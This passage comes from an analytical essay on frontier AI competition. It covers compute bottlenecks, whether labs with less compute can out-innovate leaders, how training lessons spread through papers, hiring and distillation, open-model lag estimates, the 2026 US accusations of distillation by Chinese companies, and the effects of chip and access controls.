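The first version's result isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate was 0.89, although they say this version showed easy substitution in every check they tried. With a standard error of 0.10, that estimate is consistent with a value of 1, but even 1 is much less favorable to a small lab than 2.58.

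Even a σ below 1 can leave room for large gains. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case with ρ = −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83. With compute fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. A σ near zero would allow almost no speedup. The second version of the model points to such a value, but its data are too weak to establish it.

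If the second version is right and progress depends on experiments near the size of a lab's own final models, a small lab that trains small models could run as many of them as a large lab that trains large ones. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai spent about $7 on other research for each dollar it spent on final runs, and OpenAI spent about $9, although OpenAI's budget was 23 times as large. The small lab would fall behind in experiments only if it tried to train models as large as the larger lab's.

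### Can a lab with less compute innovate faster?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could overtake them by inventing better methods. The case for the smaller labs is that scarce compute forces them to look for savings. They can also take bigger risks, because a failed final run costs them far less than it would cost a leading lab.

Epoch AI found this unconvincing. A lab with more compute can run more experiments, test ideas at larger scale, and benefit more from methods whose gains grow with scale. It can also hire better people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Many of the most important innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from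 Google and OpenAI.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google and OpenAI had many researchers as well as many chips, and the Transformer paper needed only one machine with eight GPUs. Epoch AI concedes that these discoveries may not have required much compute, but considers it telling that labs with a lot of compute made them. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of having more researchers, someone would have to compare discoveries per researcher at labs with different amounts of compute.

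A lab with ten times its rival's compute could take the same risks as that rival by giving a tenth of its compute to a team that is allowed to try unlikely ideas. The team's failures would not endanger the lab's next major model. Whether large companies do this depends on how they are managed, and nobody has published data on it.

DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether more experimentation brings faster gains. It invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model keeps in memory while generating text, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, though that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Both inventions save memory or computation, which fits Barnett's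 suggestion that scarcity changes the kind of innovation researchers pursue but doesn't show that scarcity makes them innovate faster.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI very roughly guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 resembled, used ten times as much. But R1 came out after o1, when DeepSeek already knew that reasoning training worked, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from DeepSeek's own discoveries and how much from what it learned from OpenAI.

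The regression estimates by Mertens and colleagues imply that, among the larger models from major developers, DeepSeek used compute about seven times as efficiently as Meta but only a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI. These figures come from just 61 models and depend on how the researchers counted compute. If they counted all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters instead of only the active ones, they overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute 18-fold and made DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was.

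The comparison with OpenAI fits Epoch AI's view, but the one with Meta doesn't, because Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek. Epoch AI also says that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. So having more compute for experiments doesn't guarantee better methods. Magic, another small company, reports a more efficient recipe than any of the leading open models it tested, at least in the subjects it chose to focus on.

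These cases don't contradict Epoch AI's narrower claim that labs short of compute are unlikely to innovate much faster than the leaders. DeepSeek and Magic are known because they succeeded, and many companies with similar budgets have produced nothing comparable. A fair test would follow every lab of a given size from the start, including those that later failed.

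## How quickly one lab's lessons reach its competitors

A lab that learns faster than its competitors keeps its advantage only until they learn the same things. They can do this by reading its papers, hiring its staff, noticing what it has shown to be possible, or training on its models' outputs. Competitors learn different kinds of lessons from each.

### Papers and open models

Papers mainly describe methods, such as architectures, optimizers and fixes for unstable training. For example, in written testimony to a US House committee, Chan describes how Z.ai adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a published design that reduces the computation that attention requires. When a developer also releases a model's weights, other labs can inspect the exact architecture and test it. But most papers leave out the training data and failed experiments, so a competitor learns what worked but not which of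 its own ideas to drop.

Copying a published method also takes time. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. A lab that reads everything and publishes little benefits most from published research, and the largest US companies come close to doing that.

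### Hiring, and Meta's change of course

Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that papers leave out. An engineer who has worked on a large run remembers which ideas failed, which warning signs mattered and roughly what a good result looks like. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. This knowledge therefore probably moves between US companies more than it moves to China, although a few people who returned to China hold important posts, including Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin.

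Meta's recent history is a rough test of whether hiring can replace a lab's own record of successful runs. In 2025, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and hired heavily for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored slightly higher two months earlier. Meta was still near the front in September, when The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) listed it among four US companies with newer models ranked above Moonshot's Kimi K3.

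Meta's efficiency seems to have improved too. Its models before Llama 4 did much worse than DeepSeek's in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, while Meta's Muse Spark did much better than Kimi K2 in Magic's estimates. The two studies measured different things, however.

This is evidence against the idea that a lab needs its own unbroken series of good runs to compete. It doesn't show that hiring was enough, because Meta already had an enormous supply of chips, training software developed over years and everything other labs had published, and outsiders can't tell how much the new staff contributed. Few other companies could afford to do the same.

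### Knowing that something is possible

Sometimes a competitor learns little more than that a goal can be reached. One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture but not its details or how DeepMind had trained it. That was enough for RoseTTAFold to score 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may explain much of the gap, but Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much compute.

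Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, most of Anthropic's delay came after it had reproduced the method, since it didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. These delays don't include any time between OpenAI finishing its model and announcing it.

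One lab's success can also determine what other companies work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source familiar with DeepSeek who thinks the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022.

### Training on a competitor's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It transfers the stronger model's skills but not its developers' training methods, which the outputs don't reveal. It also needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples from R1, about 4 billion tokens by Ho's estimate, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table shows how well the resulting models did on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science (GPQA).

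| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model can solve most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore save a lab a huge amount of compute if it wants one narrow skill, but much less if it wants a good general model. Ho tentatively guesses that the saving for general models is several-fold, but less than tenfold.

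The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reached a similar estimate. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP started from the top US labs' roughly 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese labs. From past trends, it estimated that this should put the US labs about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. That is half the lead, and half of a 16-fold advantage on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 4, which fits Ho's guess. The two estimates aren't independent, however, because both rely on the experiments with R1.

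According to ChinaTalk, competitors can also follow a leading lab by buying the same training materials, without using its outputs. Leading labs pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which the suppliers often sell to others months later for much less.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, it estimated an average delay of three months up to October 2025. Its newer figure, for January to May 2026, is four months.

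The four-month figure can count an open model as caught up even if its score is slightly lower. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the delay rose to six months.

Delays for particular skills are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for a test of reasoning from photographs about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

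| Comparison | Period or date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Chinese and US models, overall | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (UK institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

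The true delays are probably longer. Developers can tune models for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Release dates also understate the lead, because US labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this.

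Results also change quickly over time and vary between tests. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg analysis in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4 on one benchmark. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best US model 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

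### Why a constant delay can be misleading

A delay in months measures how old the leader's equivalent model is, but not how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

The same delay represents a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A seven-month delay equals about 8 points at the first rate and 3.5 at the second. The faster rate also suggests that the stricter rule for open models is probably more realistic. At 14 points a year, a four-month delay should mean a gap of about 5 points and a six-month delay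 a gap of 7. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, which is closer to the six-month figure.

The gap in ability between two labs depends on their compute as well as their efficiency. Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by efficiency, grows tenfold a year. A competitor seven months behind then has about a quarter as much effective compute. If it also has a quarter of the training compute, the two labs are equally efficient. Now suppose the leader's advantage in training compute grows to 16-fold but the competitor stays seven months behind. The competitor must then have become about four times as efficient as the leader.

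A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while catching up in efficiency, or while falling further behind in efficiency but buying chips faster. If a follower's apparent efficiency comes from distillation, part of it reflects compute the leader used, and the follower would lose that part if it lost access to the leader's new outputs.

### Catching up with less compute

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the minimum fell. Between 2023 and 2025, the weighted average rate of decline was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. Even the median is far above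 Ho and colleagues' estimate of about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

Critics objected that a few large, inefficient models, particularly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. If the first model to reach a score uses compute inefficiently, the next one makes progress look very fast. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, so they don't explain most of the estimate. But such models can still distort it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from one week of progress in training efficiency. The rates at individual score levels also ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is very noisy.

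These figures measure how quickly the training compute needed to match a model falls, not how quickly labs discover better methods. Like the regression by Mertens and colleagues, they leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. They also count reasoning models' higher scores as reductions in training compute, although those models use much more compute to answer each question. MIRI's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

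If the training compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, a competitor seven months behind could match the leader's old model with a fifth of the compute that model used. If it falls 60-fold a year, the competitor would need only an eleventh. In January 2026, for example, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

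### Does fast catch-up show that data matters most?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that data is the main driver of AI progress because open models catch up so quickly. A competitor can collect data by querying a public model, but can't learn its hyperparameters, training tricks or small architectural improvements that way. If those accounted for most of the progress, Patel argues, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

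Some evidence supports Patel's view. In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reprinted from The Economist, says Zhang acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Patel and Han's experiment with public recipes and datasets also found that better data had contributed more than better recipes.

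But many training methods spread quickly, and the argument depends on their spreading slowly. Competitors can find a good learning rate with small runs that use a few percent of the final run's compute, even though they can't read one from a model's answers. They can also copy published designs such as mixture of experts, Muon and QK-norm. If better methods produced two-thirds of all progress and reached every competitor within four months, followers would be just as close behind as if data had produced most of the progress and spread at the same speed. The speed at which competitors catch up therefore shows how fast lessons spread, but it doesn't show which lessons matter most.

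Beren's more technical objection, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), is that labs mostly use distilled data to give a model some initial skill, and the large gains come afterward, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute at this stage because the model needs to learn from what it would do itself. A lab therefore has to build its own varied tasks, reliable graders and training software. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from, though this was less efficient.

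Beren believes that data, rather than better architectures, has driven most progress, but disputes that a competitor can get the most valuable data just by querying a model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that a lab has to do the expensive part of reinforcement learning itself. It also warns that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, so distilling well takes its own research.

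US labs' efforts to block distillation could help settle how important distilled data is to Chinese models. If it is as important as Patel thinks, those models should fall further behind in 2027, but if Beren is right, they should slow down only a little.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's total is too small to matter, but the other two companies' exchanges could meaningfully improve a model. Interconnects estimates that those exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens combined, compared with 20 billion in one of the main post-training datasets for Olmo 3. In September, Anthropic reported that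 five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

On September 8, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists the six companies named in the advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation was a core part of several companies' strategies, had narrowed the gap with US models and had reduced research costs. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* adds that the agencies accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3.

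China rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because US developers have distilled Chinese models.

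The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs. The US complaint is about the scale of the distillation, the use of false accounts and the breach of terms of service. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

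### What labs keep secret

To make it harder for competitors to distill their models by training on the outputs, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The measures may also cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect a coding agent's edits and commands, which customers have to be able to see. A competitor can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running tests.

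Labs also keep some results private even when they don't reveal how to reproduce them. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report on its research, partly to avoid helping competitors, and OpenAI kept its pretraining losses private until November 2026. A competitor that sees such losses learns that pretraining still has room to improve, so it can invest more confidently in looking for the improvements. Keeping the losses private also makes it harder for outsiders to measure whether a lab's lead is growing.

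### Chips, access and stolen weights

Because of these differences, each kind of policy control affects different lessons. Limits on chip exports reduce the number and size of a competitor's experiments and the amount of reinforcement learning it can do, but they don't stop it from reading papers or querying models. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since a lab that can't buy enough chips can pay for outputs generated on someone else's. It also argues that distillation would be far harder to restrict than chip sales, because users can reach a model through so many routes.

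If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, as IFP calculates, a fourfold advantage is worth 6.5. Stopping all distillation would then lengthen the US lead by roughly as much as quadrupling its compute advantage.

Both kinds of restriction became stricter in autumn 2026. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that the delay for Chinese models could grow to nine months. Because the measures came so close together, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

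Protecting a model's weights from theft is a separate problem from protecting what a lab has learned about training. A thief would get a finished model and could generate unlimited outputs from it, but would not get the training data, the logs or the record of failed experiments. To protect those lessons, a lab also has to secure its code and internal results, and it can't make departing employees forget them.

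Restrictions could also push Chinese companies to develop more of their own methods. Zhang reportedly gave this as a reason for ByteDance's ban, arguing that distillation would help the company keep closing the gap with the leaders but make it hard to overtake them. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it has other income, but companies that depend on selling their models may not be able to.

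The channels also affect what would happen if US labs slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, since they would have fewer new models to learn from, so the US could regulate AI without losing its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data and those that depend on the US. The larger the domestic part, the weaker ChinaTalk's argument, and we can't tell how large that part is from the number of months Chinese models are behind.
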